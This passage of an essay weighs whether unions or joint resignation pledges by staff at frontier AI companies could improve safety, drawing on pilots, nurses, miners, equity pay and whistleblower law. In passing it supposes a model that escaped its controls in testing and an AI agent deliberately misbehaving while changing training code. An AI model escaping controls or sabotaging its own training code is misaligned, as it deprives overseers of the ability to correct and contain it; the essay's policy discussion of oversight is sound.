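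A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* observes that when cautious staff leave for an employer that takes safety more seriously, they make a cautious union less likely at the companies they leave. The strongest safety union might therefore form at the company that already takes safety most seriously, where it is least needed.

Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about whether worried staff should quit. Alexander objects to a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), in which staff resign and warn the public regardless of what rival companies do. He wants a global pause but doubts it will happen, and he thinks that without one, a great deal will depend on having people inside the companies who take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that this fallback matters but thinks people who quit and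 raise the alarm usually help.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gives each of them some support. It got the public's attention, although *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also credits the AI chief executives who called for a slowdown soon afterward. But the colleagues who backed Coxon and stayed at Anthropic include Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

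A union could slow the loss of such people. Employees have less reason to resign if they have a way to object and a union that will contest a dismissal. The union could do much less about hiring, because the company would still choose whom to interview.

### Handing the lead to a careless rival

A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that even a cautious union could make matters worse if it existed at only one company. If Anthropic's staff won a year's delay to its next model, customers would switch to whichever company had the best product, and the world's most powerful AI might then belong to a company with weaker safeguards.

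The objection that a delay would let less careful companies take the lead is stronger when the delay is long and the lead is small. In a discussion of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a joint work stoppage, one commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If so, a careful company in the lead could spend two extra weeks on outside tests and stay ahead, but it could not pause for a year without losing its lead. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause at a single company but weak against most of the safeguards that a union might realistically win.

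Some people reject the assumption that a rival would carry on. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone else would build the same thing after a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had closed and called its own product horribly dangerous. Governments might well react to such a shutdown. Nobody has tried either a shutdown or a strike, but a strike would be less of a shock, partly because outsiders might suspect it was about pay.

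The more practical answer is to organize at several companies. One commenter on the union threads suggests a "Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI", in the spirit of the group that atomic scientists formed after the Second World War. It would not bargain, so it wouldn't need a majority at any company, and it could have members at every frontier company and in several countries. Much like ALPA's safety arm, it could study hazards and press governments for rules, but unlike ALPA as a whole, it could not make an employer negotiate.

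Another commenter considers the workers who make AI companies' chips and other hardware. The frontier companies depend on a few suppliers, so a work stoppage at those suppliers could delay them all at once without letting a rival take the lead. It would also let a few thousand factory workers decide how fast the whole world got a new technology.

### Nobody elected the researchers

AI researchers have no better claim to make that decision than factory workers do. The researchers know more about the models, but a delay would also affect patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, or a country that fears falling behind. Few of the people a delay would hurt have any say in whom OpenAI hires.

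The closest thing to a developed version of this objection is aimed at AI companies rather than their staff. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against plans in which the people who consider themselves responsible build powerful AI first and then decide what to do with it. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have shifted from wanting broad coalitions to trusting small ones. A union of researchers would also be a small coalition, drawn from much the same circles.

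Some people in Washington already resent the researchers' influence. Curi reports that policymakers are frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy, though a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Negotiators rarely like anyone who complicates a deal, but an elected government can reasonably ask why its agreements with a company must now also satisfy that company's top scientists.

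AI lab staff are unelected, but so are executives such as Altman and Amodei. If staff can refuse to go along with a decision, they take power from executives and investors, not from voters. Staff who want more caution may even be closer to public opinion. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* cites polling from a few years ago in which 72 percent of Americans wanted to slow AI down. But a poll doesn't authorize staff to act for the public, and the same researchers might later want something the public hates.

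How much authority the staff need depends on what they ask for. A captain needs no mandate to refuse to take off in icy conditions, because the refusal only keeps passengers out of danger until someone has dealt with the ice. A group that set the speed of AI development for everyone would need a much stronger claim to authority. Researchers who demand that outside evaluators test a model, or that Congress write a rule, are asking someone else to decide. The "Pacing the Frontier" signers did this when they addressed the US government, so their letter is easier to defend on this ground than a strike would be.

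### Unions and cartels

Some free-market critics see a union as a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit supply to raise prices, with labor as the thing sold. Governments usually forbid cartels, and at least one participant in the debate over AI unions would ban both cartels and unions for the same reason. In this view, scarce and highly paid AI researchers are among the last people who should be allowed to act together.

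Technical staff could abuse a safety role. Suppose a union demanded that a human engineer review every change that an AI agent makes to the company's training code. The reviewers might catch a dangerous mistake or an agent that was deliberately misbehaving, but the rule would also guarantee their jobs. As with the pilots' 1,500-hour rule, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the real motive was safety or job security.

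Defenders of joint restraint often compare AI companies to fishing boats that share a lake. Each boat does better by catching more, but if they all do, the lake will soon be empty. If the owners agree to catch less, they are behaving like a cartel and the price of fish may rise, but the agreement also ensures there will be fish next year. With AI, much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, which economists call an externality. A company that ignores this harm will build too much too soon, so holding back can leave society better off even when it looks like price-fixing.

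The critics accept that such harm can justify restraint, but they want the government to impose it, for example through a tax on fish, because sellers who restrain themselves will choose the restraint that suits them. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a law to a union contract wherever a law is available. It is less persuasive while there is no law, because overfishing continues in the meantime.

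A group can also restrain its members without rationing anything. Some fishing communities take turns at the best spots, which prevents fights without setting a price. AI staff could likewise ask every company to put its models through the same outside tests. One way to distinguish such a request from a cartel's demand is to check whether the staff gain from it. Outside testing may delay a product and reduce the value of employees' stock, while a limit on hiring would raise their pay.

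### A pledge to resign together

One proposed substitute for a union, which avoids union law altogether, is for staff to promise publicly that they will resign together if the company breaks a particular safety promise. For example, a researcher might join a company because of its safety promises and tell the boss which broken promise would be a reason to quit. If the company then breaks that promise, one resignation will not change the decision, and if the researcher stays, nobody will believe the next threat. The situation would be different if 300 colleagues had publicly promised to leave on the same day.

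To make their threat to resign believable, the employees would agree on a few red lines and sign identical wording, since management could ignore hundreds of slightly different promises. A third party would collect the signatures and tell the company how many people had signed, but not who. If the company later seemed to cross a line, the third party would judge whether it had, and if so, all the signers would resign.

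Suppose the red line was releasing a model that had escaped its controls in testing, before outside evaluators confirmed that the company had fixed the fault. An executive who wanted to release such a model in March would have to weigh a few months' revenue against losing 300 people, many of them hard to replace. The executive might then decide to wait, and nobody would have to resign.

The pledge is useful only as a threat. If the signers carried it out, they would give up their jobs, unvested stock and influence, and the company would lose its most cautious employees all at once. This makes the red lines hard to draft. Nobody will believe that employees would sacrifice millions of dollars over a minor breach, but a line that only a catastrophe could cross would trigger the pledge too late.

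OpenAI's staff were in a much easier position in 2023. They were reacting to something that had already happened and that nobody disputed, and Microsoft had jobs for them. The pledge's signers would be promising to act on a future event that the company would probably deny. Many of them are in the United States on work visas. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after leaving a job. A nonprofit could offer to hire them, since some nonprofits are exempt from the annual limit on these visas, but it would need real work and salaries for dozens of people at a time it couldn't predict.

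An employer would have several ways around the pledge:

- It could keep to the wording. If the red line mentions a "release", the company can use the model internally, or offer a "preview" to chosen customers.
- It could control the evidence. The third party cannot judge a test result it has never seen, and employees who pass one on may lose their jobs for mishandling confidential information, as OpenAI said of the three people it fired in October.
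- It could work out who had probably signed and move them to less important projects. A commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guesses that a company would rather sideline someone who refused to make models more capable than create a martyr by firing them.
- It could wait, and hire enough people (or run enough AI agents) that 300 departures no longer hurt.

Better drafting would help with the first two problems, but no wording can stop an employer from making its signers less important. The red line could cover internal use, and signers could require the company to answer the third party's questions every few months and treat a refusal as a breach.

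*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a different pledge that also tries to deal with rival companies. Each signer promises to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough people sign at every frontier company. Signers wouldn't have to resign, because they could take leave or do only safety research at work. Their names would stay secret until enough people had signed, while a website showed a running count for each company without identifying it. No third party would have to judge whether a breach had occurred, because the stoppage would start once the counts were high enough.

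This gives the least willing company a veto. The proposal's first list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the threshold were 50 people at each and only ten signed at DeepSeek, thousands of signatures elsewhere would achieve nothing. Chinese researchers might also face consequences worse than losing a job. Even collecting the names is risky, since the proposal's author knows of no completely safe way to confirm that someone works at a company without the employer finding out.

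Either pledge could be useful even if nobody walked out. A company that wanted the public to believe its safety promises could encourage its staff to sign, because people who would lose a fortune if the company broke those promises would presumably sign only if they expected it to keep them. If a company advertised its concern for safety and none of its employees signed, customers and regulators could take that as a sign that the staff doubted its commitment.

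## Whether sharing the danger matters, and what equity does

AI staff who made those pledges would risk a fortune, largely for the safety of strangers. Pilots seem to face an easier choice, because preventing a crash also saves their own lives. Skeptics of an AI union can therefore argue that pilots want what their passengers want, whereas AI staff own equity that gains value when their company moves fast, and other people suffer if something goes wrong.

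The half about pilots is weaker than it looks, because flying has become so safe that a pilot's own risk explains only a little of what pilot unions do. Nurses and air traffic controllers face almost none of the danger they guard against, yet their unions work for safety too. The half about equity is stronger, though it applies much more to a long pause than to a few weeks of extra testing.

### What a pilot's own risk is worth

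The argument fits the first airmail pilots well. The US Post Office employed about 200 pilots to fly the mail between 1918 and 1927, and more than 30 of them died doing it. Airline flying was less deadly by 1931, when pilots founded ALPA, but managers still pressed crews to take off in bad weather, and resisting that pressure could save a member's life.

Flying is now far safer. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. A short-haul pilot might make 400 flights a year. Even if every fatal accident killed both pilots, that pilot's chance of dying in a crash would be about 1 in 14,500 a year.

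Economists price such risks with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,320 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the Department of Transportation used for 2023. At that value, the pilot's risk is worth about $900 a year, or 0.4 percent of the $226,600 that the median US airline pilot earned in 2024.

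The sum is even smaller at US passenger airlines. Between March 2009, just after the Colgan crash, and February 2025, only one crash killed the pilots of a passenger flight at a major US airline or its regional partners. Those airlines made well over 100 million flights in that time, so the same pilot's risk would be worth about $50 a year or less. One crash is too few to give a reliable rate, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with a pilot's pay.

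A union adds up its members' small stakes. At the worldwide rate, eliminating the risk to ALPA's 80,000 pilots would be worth about $73 million a year, enough to justify a large safety staff if it could remove much of the danger. A pilot's risk is also far higher at some moments than the yearly average. If taking off with ice on the wings carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal crash, turning back is worth $13,200 to the captain, who gives up almost nothing by doing so. Sharing the danger probably makes captains more reliable at such moments.

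It explains much less about the union's years of work on rest rules and accident investigations. Pilots have other reasons to do that work. Rest rules make their lives easier, and a mistake that hurts nobody can still end a career, costing a pilot with 20 working years left more than $4 million in pay.

Some disputes have also persisted despite the shared danger. Since 2000, the NTSB has asked for cockpit video recorders, which could help prevent crashes that kill pilots. ALPA opposes them, partly because it fears that footage would leak or that airlines would use it to discipline crews.

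### Controllers and nurses

An air traffic controller can cause a collision without being hurt. If shared danger were essential, controllers' unions should care much less about safety than pilots' unions do. The strike of August 1981 is consistent with that. About 13,000 US controllers walked out, mainly for higher pay, a shorter week and earlier retirement, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. But the union that controllers formed afterward has pressed for safer staffing levels, and since 2008 it has helped the FAA run a confidential reporting program. Controllers were in no more physical danger in 2008 than in 1981, so something else must explain the change.

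Airline dispatchers also work in offices, and they share with the captain the legal power to stop a flight. Nobody seems to have shown that they are more willing than captains to let an unsafe flight depart.

Nurses provide better evidence, because researchers can compare hospitals. *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality* (Ash and Seago, 2004) found that heart-attack mortality in California hospitals was 5.5 percent lower where nurses had a union, after allowing for differences between patients and between hospitals. The reason could still be that nurses tend to unionize at hospitals that were already better.

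Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016) dealt with much of this problem in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*. They compared Californian hospitals where nurses had voted for a union between 1996 and 2005 with hospitals where the vote had failed. The hospitals with new unions did better on 12 of 13 outcomes that nursing could plausibly affect, such as lung failure, and the largest improvements came in the year the nurses unionized. Hospitals where nurses sought a union had been getting worse beforehand, so it is hard to attribute the results to nurses choosing good hospitals. However, the unions were not assigned at random, and hospitals where most nurses vote yes may differ from those where most vote no.

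A likely explanation is that nurses' unions ask for more nurses on each shift. This makes the work more bearable and makes it more likely that somebody notices when a patient stops breathing properly. Nurses have reason to want more staff even though they don't share the patients' danger.

The same unions can also hurt patients. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examined nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 and found that patients admitted during a strike were nearly a fifth more likely to die in hospital. A nurses' union that has improved care for years can therefore still put patients at risk for a few weeks to win a dispute.

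### Coal miners, who do share the danger

Miners die in the explosions and roof falls they fail to prevent. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the law professor Alison Morantz compared union and nonunion underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size. Union mines had roughly 15 to 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations, and roughly 30 to 80 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths were rare. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit, and the two groups of mines may have differed in ways Morantz could not measure.

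Union mines also reported more total injuries, even though they had fewer severe ones. Morantz attributes this to differences in how union and nonunion mines report minor injuries, which are easier to leave unreported than an amputation. Unionized miners may be less afraid to report a sprained back. This suggests that the first sign of a union's value at an AI company might be a rise in reported problems.

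Shared danger can't explain the gap between union and nonunion miners, because both worked underground. If the union caused the difference, it did so by giving miners a way to act on their fear.

A union can also fail people who are in real danger. In November 1968, an explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Tony Boyle, who led the United Mine Workers but did not work underground, came to the site and praised the company's safety record. The following February, about 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike without the national union's approval and won a state law on compensation for black lung disease. ALPA avoids some of this problem because many of its safety volunteers and leaders still fly.

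The better unions all make many demands that help both their members and the public, such as more nurses, more rest for pilots and protection for people who report mistakes. AI staff could make similar demands, such as more time to test a model before launch. But unlike a nurse who wins a slower shift, an AI researcher who wins a slower launch might lose a large part of her savings.

### What AI staff own

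Startup equity typically vests over four years. Anthropic's became much easier to value on November 19, 2026, when the company went public at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91, so the average option was worth about $80. Employees also had about a billion restricted stock units, which become shares once the employee has worked there long enough. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

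The average is a poor guide to what any one person holds. The prospectus gives only totals, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) points out, and the average ignores taxes and the cost of exercising the options. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million each. Fore puts the second group at 400 or more. About half the staff may hold less than $10 million, which is still far more than most unions' members have ever had to lose.

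The restricted stock units matter most here, because their holders had not yet worked long enough to receive the shares. At $83 a share, the units were worth about $85 billion, an average of $16 million per employee, though the company surely had not spread them evenly.

OpenAI is still private, so its employees can mostly sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. According to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 36氪, about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years, which excluded recent hires.

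OpenAI then bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion (金融界, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). Anthropic's staff seemed less eager to sell. Earlier in 2026 they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the public offering.

OpenAI keeps postponing its own IPO. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported in September that Altman would not rush it. By December the company expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It had also lowered its target valuation for a new funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, EconoTimes, 2026). An OpenAI engineer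 who publicly describes a frightening test result might now delay a payday for thousands of colleagues. Some of them would be furious, including a few who privately agreed with the engineer.

### Whether equity rewards speed

Shares rise when investors expect more profit, and investors in frontier AI companies mostly expect that profit to come from better models. The link is unusually direct in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, employees' shares will be worth most if the company succeeds in automating their jobs.

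But shareholders also lose money when a company causes a disaster, so equity gives staff some reason to prevent one. This reason is strongest for harms that investors would notice and blame on the company. An employee who stops a model from deleting customers' files is probably protecting the share price. Equity gives much less reason to prevent a harm that nobody can trace back to the company.

A modest delay may cost shareholders very little. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month, according to a headline in EconoTimes, yet its public offering still raised more money than any before it. It might have raised even more without the delay, but any such effect was too small to see. By contrast, the shares fell from $97.17 at the end of the first day's trading to $88.30 at the end of the second, with no pause in AI development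 to explain the drop. Someone with $10 million of stock at the first day's close lost about $900,000.

Pilots have owned equity too. In 1994 United Airlines employees, led by the pilots, accepted pay cuts in return for 55 percent of the company. In the summer of 2000 United's pilots refused overtime during a contract dispute, and the airline canceled thousands of flights. The pilots were the largest group of owners, but each would keep all of any raise and bear only a small part of the loss in share value. So owning stock doesn't stop workers from disrupting their employer when they expect to gain from it. AI staff who slowed a launch for the public's benefit would also lose share value, but they would get no raise to make up for it.

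### OpenAI's old power to cancel vested equity

Employees used to have good reason to fear losing equity they had already earned. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity. The paperwork they signed when they joined mentioned the release, and many assumed it would be a routine promise not to sue. The document they received on leaving also barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to.

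The equity at the time took the form of profit participation units, which gave employees a claim on future profits. The units had no public market, so OpenAI could also threaten to exclude former employees from the sales where they could cash in their units. Someone who had signed, kept the units and then criticized the company might never be able to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His case shows that some people will give up a great deal to speak freely, but also how much the company could make them lose for it.

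Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company. It later said former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current employees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, ordinary stock replaced the units.

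This was a quick and nearly complete victory, and it helped that every employee had money at stake. Even employees who cared nothing about AI safety could be angry that the company might cancel pay they had already earned. An organizer choosing a first demand could learn from that.

The change protects only shares that have vested. When OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, the old threat no longer applied to their vested shares, but dismissal normally stops further shares from vesting. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contracts for researchers still forbid negative comments about the company for life. Liguori made the clause public when she resigned, and DeepMind is now considering changing it for people who have already signed.

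### What a delay is worth to one employee

Suppose an employee has $10 million of stock and expects a safety delay to lower its price by 5 percent. The delay would cost the employee $500,000. If they value their own life at $13 million, the delay is in their personal interest only if it cuts their risk of death by at least about 3.8 percentage points ($500,000 divided by $13 million).

For the delay to be worth the lost money, an employee who puts the chance of death from AI at 10 percent would have to believe that this one delay removed more than a third of the danger. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $13,000 to the employee, who would be $487,000 worse off. But if everyone alive faces the same danger, that reduction would prevent about 8 million expected deaths. So a purely selfish employee would turn down a delay that nearly everyone else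 should want.

The $13 million figure is probably too low for this purpose. It describes how ordinary Americans treat small risks, and people with more money usually pay more to avoid dying. They also tend to demand disproportionately more money to accept a large risk than a small one. This table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Personal cost of the delay | Life valued at $13 million | Life valued at $50 million | Life valued at $100 million |
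|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.04 points | 0.01 points | 0.005 points |
| $500,000 | 3.8 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| $5 million | 38 points | 10 points | 5 points |

*Cut in the employee's own risk of death, in percentage points, at which the delay breaks even.*

In the top row, the delay barely affects the stock. It might be two weeks of outside testing, which an employee who is worried about AI could support for selfish reasons alone. The bottom row is a long pause that wipes out much of the employee's wealth, and hardly anyone would accept that out of self-interest. Equity is therefore a serious obstacle for a union that wants to stop AI development, but a fairly minor one for a union that wants better tests.

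The captain on the icy runway does not bear all the harm of a crash either, since the captain's life is only one of perhaps 150 on the plane. Captains turn back because they lose so little by doing so, and because it removes most of the danger at once. An AI union could bring its members closer to the captain's position by reducing what they lose by being cautious, even if it could not change who shares the danger.

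### Staff who expect a catastrophe

Some AI staff reply that they do share the danger, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too and make their stock worthless. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a legal filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade faces a far greater danger than an airline pilot's 1 in 14,500 a year.

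This seems right, though incomplete, and it makes the usual contrast with pilots look backward. For people who hold such beliefs, the personal stake is worth more than a million dollars, compared with $900 for a pilot.

A stake like that still may not lead to caution. AI researchers disagree about the danger of their work, while pilots largely agree about the danger of ice. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand has a personal stake of only $13,000, and no instrument can show whether that researcher or a more worried colleague is right. Even the worried colleague gains nothing from a delay at one company if a rival builds the same thing a month later.

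Some staff may even believe that delay would put their own lives at risk. An American in their late thirties has roughly a 1-in-500 chance of dying in a given year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most such deaths, waiting a year for it would raise that person's risk of dying by up to 0.2 percentage points. Someone who believes AI could both prevent these deaths and cause a catastrophe has to weigh the two, and could sincerely conclude that the company should go faster. A pilot deciding whether to take off with ice on the wings faces no such tradeoff, because waiting doesn't endanger the pilot's health.

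### Fraud, lost jobs and other diffuse harms

Many of AI's likely harms would barely touch the people who build it. If criminals use a model to imitate a grandson's voice and empty a retired couple's bank account, the engineers who trained the model lose nothing, and the fraud may add slightly to their company's revenue. The engineers could not justify a delay on the grounds that it lowers their own risk of death, because the fraud does not endanger them.

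Job loss is a little different, since AI may take the engineers' jobs too. But their equity works as insurance. An Anthropic engineer replaced by AI would probably own shares that had risen for that reason and be able to retire on them, while a call-center worker replaced the same way has no shares to fall back on.

Pilot unions are a poor model for harms like these. Aircraft noise and carbon emissions affect millions of people a little, and pilots no more than anyone else. When the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, ALPA sided with the US airlines and supported a 2012 law that let the government shield them from the charge. The union had fought the same employers for years over pilot fatigue, but the charge threatened its members' jobs without making their flights any safer. An AI union might likewise fight hard to contain a dangerous model and then join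 management in opposing a tax to help displaced workers.

Yet the most advanced organizing drive at a frontier AI company, at DeepMind's London office, grew largely out of concern for people in Gaza, not for the staff or their families. Liguori told Steinhorn that she resigned because she felt too ashamed to work for Google. Shame and anger can evidently provide some of the motivation that fear is supposed to provide for pilots.

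Money may have made this easier. DeepMind's employees receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also earns money from search, advertising and YouTube. Refusing one military contract would hardly move the stock price, so the organizers could follow their consciences at little financial cost. The drive doesn't show how many would still do so if the demand threatened half their savings.

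### Paying staff differently

The most obvious remedy is to pay people in cash. A researcher on a high salary with no stock would lose nothing if a launch slipped by six months. But doing this for everyone would be very hard. Anthropic would have needed $85 billion to buy out the unvested stock units at the offering price, more than the $81.3 billion it raised by going public. Investors would be unlikely to provide that much money to make employees less concerned about the share price.

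Cash would be more practical for the people who decide whether a model is safe. US rules already forbid auditors from owning stock in the companies they audit. An AI company could pay its evaluators in cash, or in a fund that holds shares in many industries, at a rate that roughly matches what their colleagues earn in stock. The evaluators would still depend on the company for their jobs. It might also be hard to recruit them for a good salary while engineers at the same company became worth $40 million.

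Protecting vesting during a dispute would cost much less. A contract could let stock continue to vest during a lawful strike, or while an employee contested a dismissal. If an arbitrator then found that the company had fired someone for reporting a hazard, the employee would receive all the stock that would have vested in the meantime. This would cost the company little if it rarely punished people for such reports, so a refusal would suggest that it expected to punish them more often. Companies can change vesting terms quickly when they want to. The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any stock vested, and that the change was meant to help them feel freer to take risks.

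Pilots show why this protection is worth having. At most US airlines, pay, routes and holidays depend heavily on seniority, and a captain who moves to a rival usually starts again at the bottom. A senior captain who quits can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, much as a researcher forfeits unvested stock. The union defends the seniority system that creates this penalty, but it also defends captains who object to something dangerous, so they can object without having to quit. AI staff could likewise keep most of their equity and still speak up, if their employer could not easily use that equity against them.

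Public offerings also help by letting employees turn their stock into money that no longer depends on their employer. Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. More shares become available in stages over the following year (MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the dates). A researcher who has moved $5 million into government bonds can lose an argument with the chief executive without putting that money at risk, and can probably afford to lose the job.

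Selling stock will not free every employee. Recent hires have little vested stock to sell, and the company can keep granting more to the people it most wants to retain. Employees who learn of a serious safety problem before the public does may not be allowed to trade on it, so those who know the most could be unable to sell when they most need to. They can largely avoid this by setting up a plan in advance to sell a fixed number of shares each month, whatever the news.

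Giving the money away does not remove the incentive either. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their stock to charity, and some employees also plan large gifts. Someone who intends to spend $20 million on malaria nets may mind a fall in the share price even more than someone who wants a yacht, because a smaller donation would save fewer children's lives. Such an employee could resist a delay with a clear conscience, and colleagues would find it hard to call that greed.

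## Pilot licenses and the authority to refuse unsafe work

No law gives an AI researcher the right to stop a dangerous training run, so she could be unable to stop one even if she didn't care about money. An airline captain, who must hold a license, has the legal right to stop a flight.

Lawmakers could not sensibly require pilot-style licenses for AI researchers today, because nobody knows enough about making AI safe to write the exam. But a captain who refuses to fly also relies on written rules that the airline has to obey and on a law against punishing people who insist on those rules. AI staff could have both without a license.

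### What the license does for a captain

One sentence of federal regulation, in eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the captain, as pilot in command, directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. An airline cannot waive this rule or hire captains who agree to give up that authority.

On a scheduled flight, the captain shares the decision to depart with a dispatcher, who plans the route and fuel and also needs a license. Section 121.533 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. Under eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, they may sign the release only if both believe the flight will be safe, so either one can prevent the departure. If either later decides the flight would be unsafe, the dispatcher has to cancel it or plan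 it differently.

The license also makes it harder for an airline to replace or pressure a captain who refuses to fly. Any replacement has to be qualified on the aircraft and follow the same rules. The FAA can revoke the license of a pilot who breaks those rules, even if the airline wanted the flight to go ahead, so a captain under pressure can tell her boss that agreeing might end her career. Engineers at an AI lab have no license to lose if they go along with a reckless launch, and they may well get a bonus for doing so.

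Airlines can still put pressure on a captain. In January 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 was struggling with a jammed tail control when a dispatcher mentioned how a diversion would affect the schedule. The plane crashed off California, killing all 88 people aboard. Poor maintenance caused the crash, but *AC 120-101*, an FAA guidance document for airlines, recounts that the NTSB also wanted the FAA to tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

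### One refused flight

On September 15, 2007, Continental Airlines captain Roger Luder was due to fly a plane from Miami to Houston. A pilot who had flown it earlier that day told Luder's co-pilot that turbulence had almost "ripped the wings off" and that a flight attendant had needed treatment at a clinic. Luder checked the logbook and found no mention of the turbulence. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts these events in *Continental Airlines, Incorporated v. Administrative Review Board* (2016).

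Continental's manual required an inspection after severe turbulence. Luder wrote the turbulence into the logbook himself and called the airline's operations center to order an inspection. Staff there told him to board the passengers, and he refused. An assistant chief pilot phoned to argue that the turbulence had been only moderate, and a maintenance manager dismissed the report as "hearsay". Luder hung up, and when they called again, he threatened to report the airline to the FAA.

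Continental then inspected the plane and found no defects. The flight left more than half an hour late. The next month the airline suspended Luder without pay for 21 flight hours and warned that it could fire him for further misconduct. It said he had called for the inspection in an unprofessional way.

The captain's final authority had kept the plane at the gate, but it did not prevent the suspension. To challenge the suspension, Luder needed a different law, 49 USC 42121, usually known as AIR21. The text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, gives airline workers 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The worker has to show that reporting a safety violation contributed to the punishment. The airline can then avoid liability only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker even without the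 report. If investigators side with the worker, they can order the airline to take the worker back, and the airline's objection does not automatically put that order on hold.

The statute mentions giving information, but not refusing to fly. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid*, the Labor Department's review board also protects employees who refuse work that they reasonably believe would make them break a safety regulation. The guide's examples include a refusal just like Luder's.

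Luder won largely because federal rules require pilots to follow the manual. The court therefore treated his refusal as a report that Continental wanted him to break the law. The law protected him even though the inspection found nothing, because he had good reason to believe the turbulence was severe. This matters for AI because many honest warnings there will also turn out to be false alarms, and few people would raise them if the law protected only those who were right.

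But winning took years. The board upheld the finding of retaliation in January 2012, according to the Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2012), and the appeals court ruled four years later. By then Luder had long stopped flying. He had done badly in simulator training that Continental ordered after the suspension, and doctors had diagnosed him with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The board blamed the airline for his decline but limited his award for lost future pay to the period before September 2011.

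Other pilots have also won reinstatement. In the Department of Labor's *Douglas v. SkyWest Airlines*, the board upheld the reinstatement of a 16-year veteran whom SkyWest had fired after he declared himself and his crew unfit to fly. In 2022 the Department of Labor ordered Metro Aviation, a helicopter ambulance company, to pay $188,000 and reinstate a pilot who had twice refused to fly in poor visibility. AVweb's *Department Of Labor Orders Pilot Reinstated After Whistleblower Investigation* reports that Metro disputed the order, saying a separate FAA investigation had not substantiated any safety violations. Both agencies could be right, since a pilot's refusal can be protected even if the safety concern was mistaken, as long as it was reasonable.

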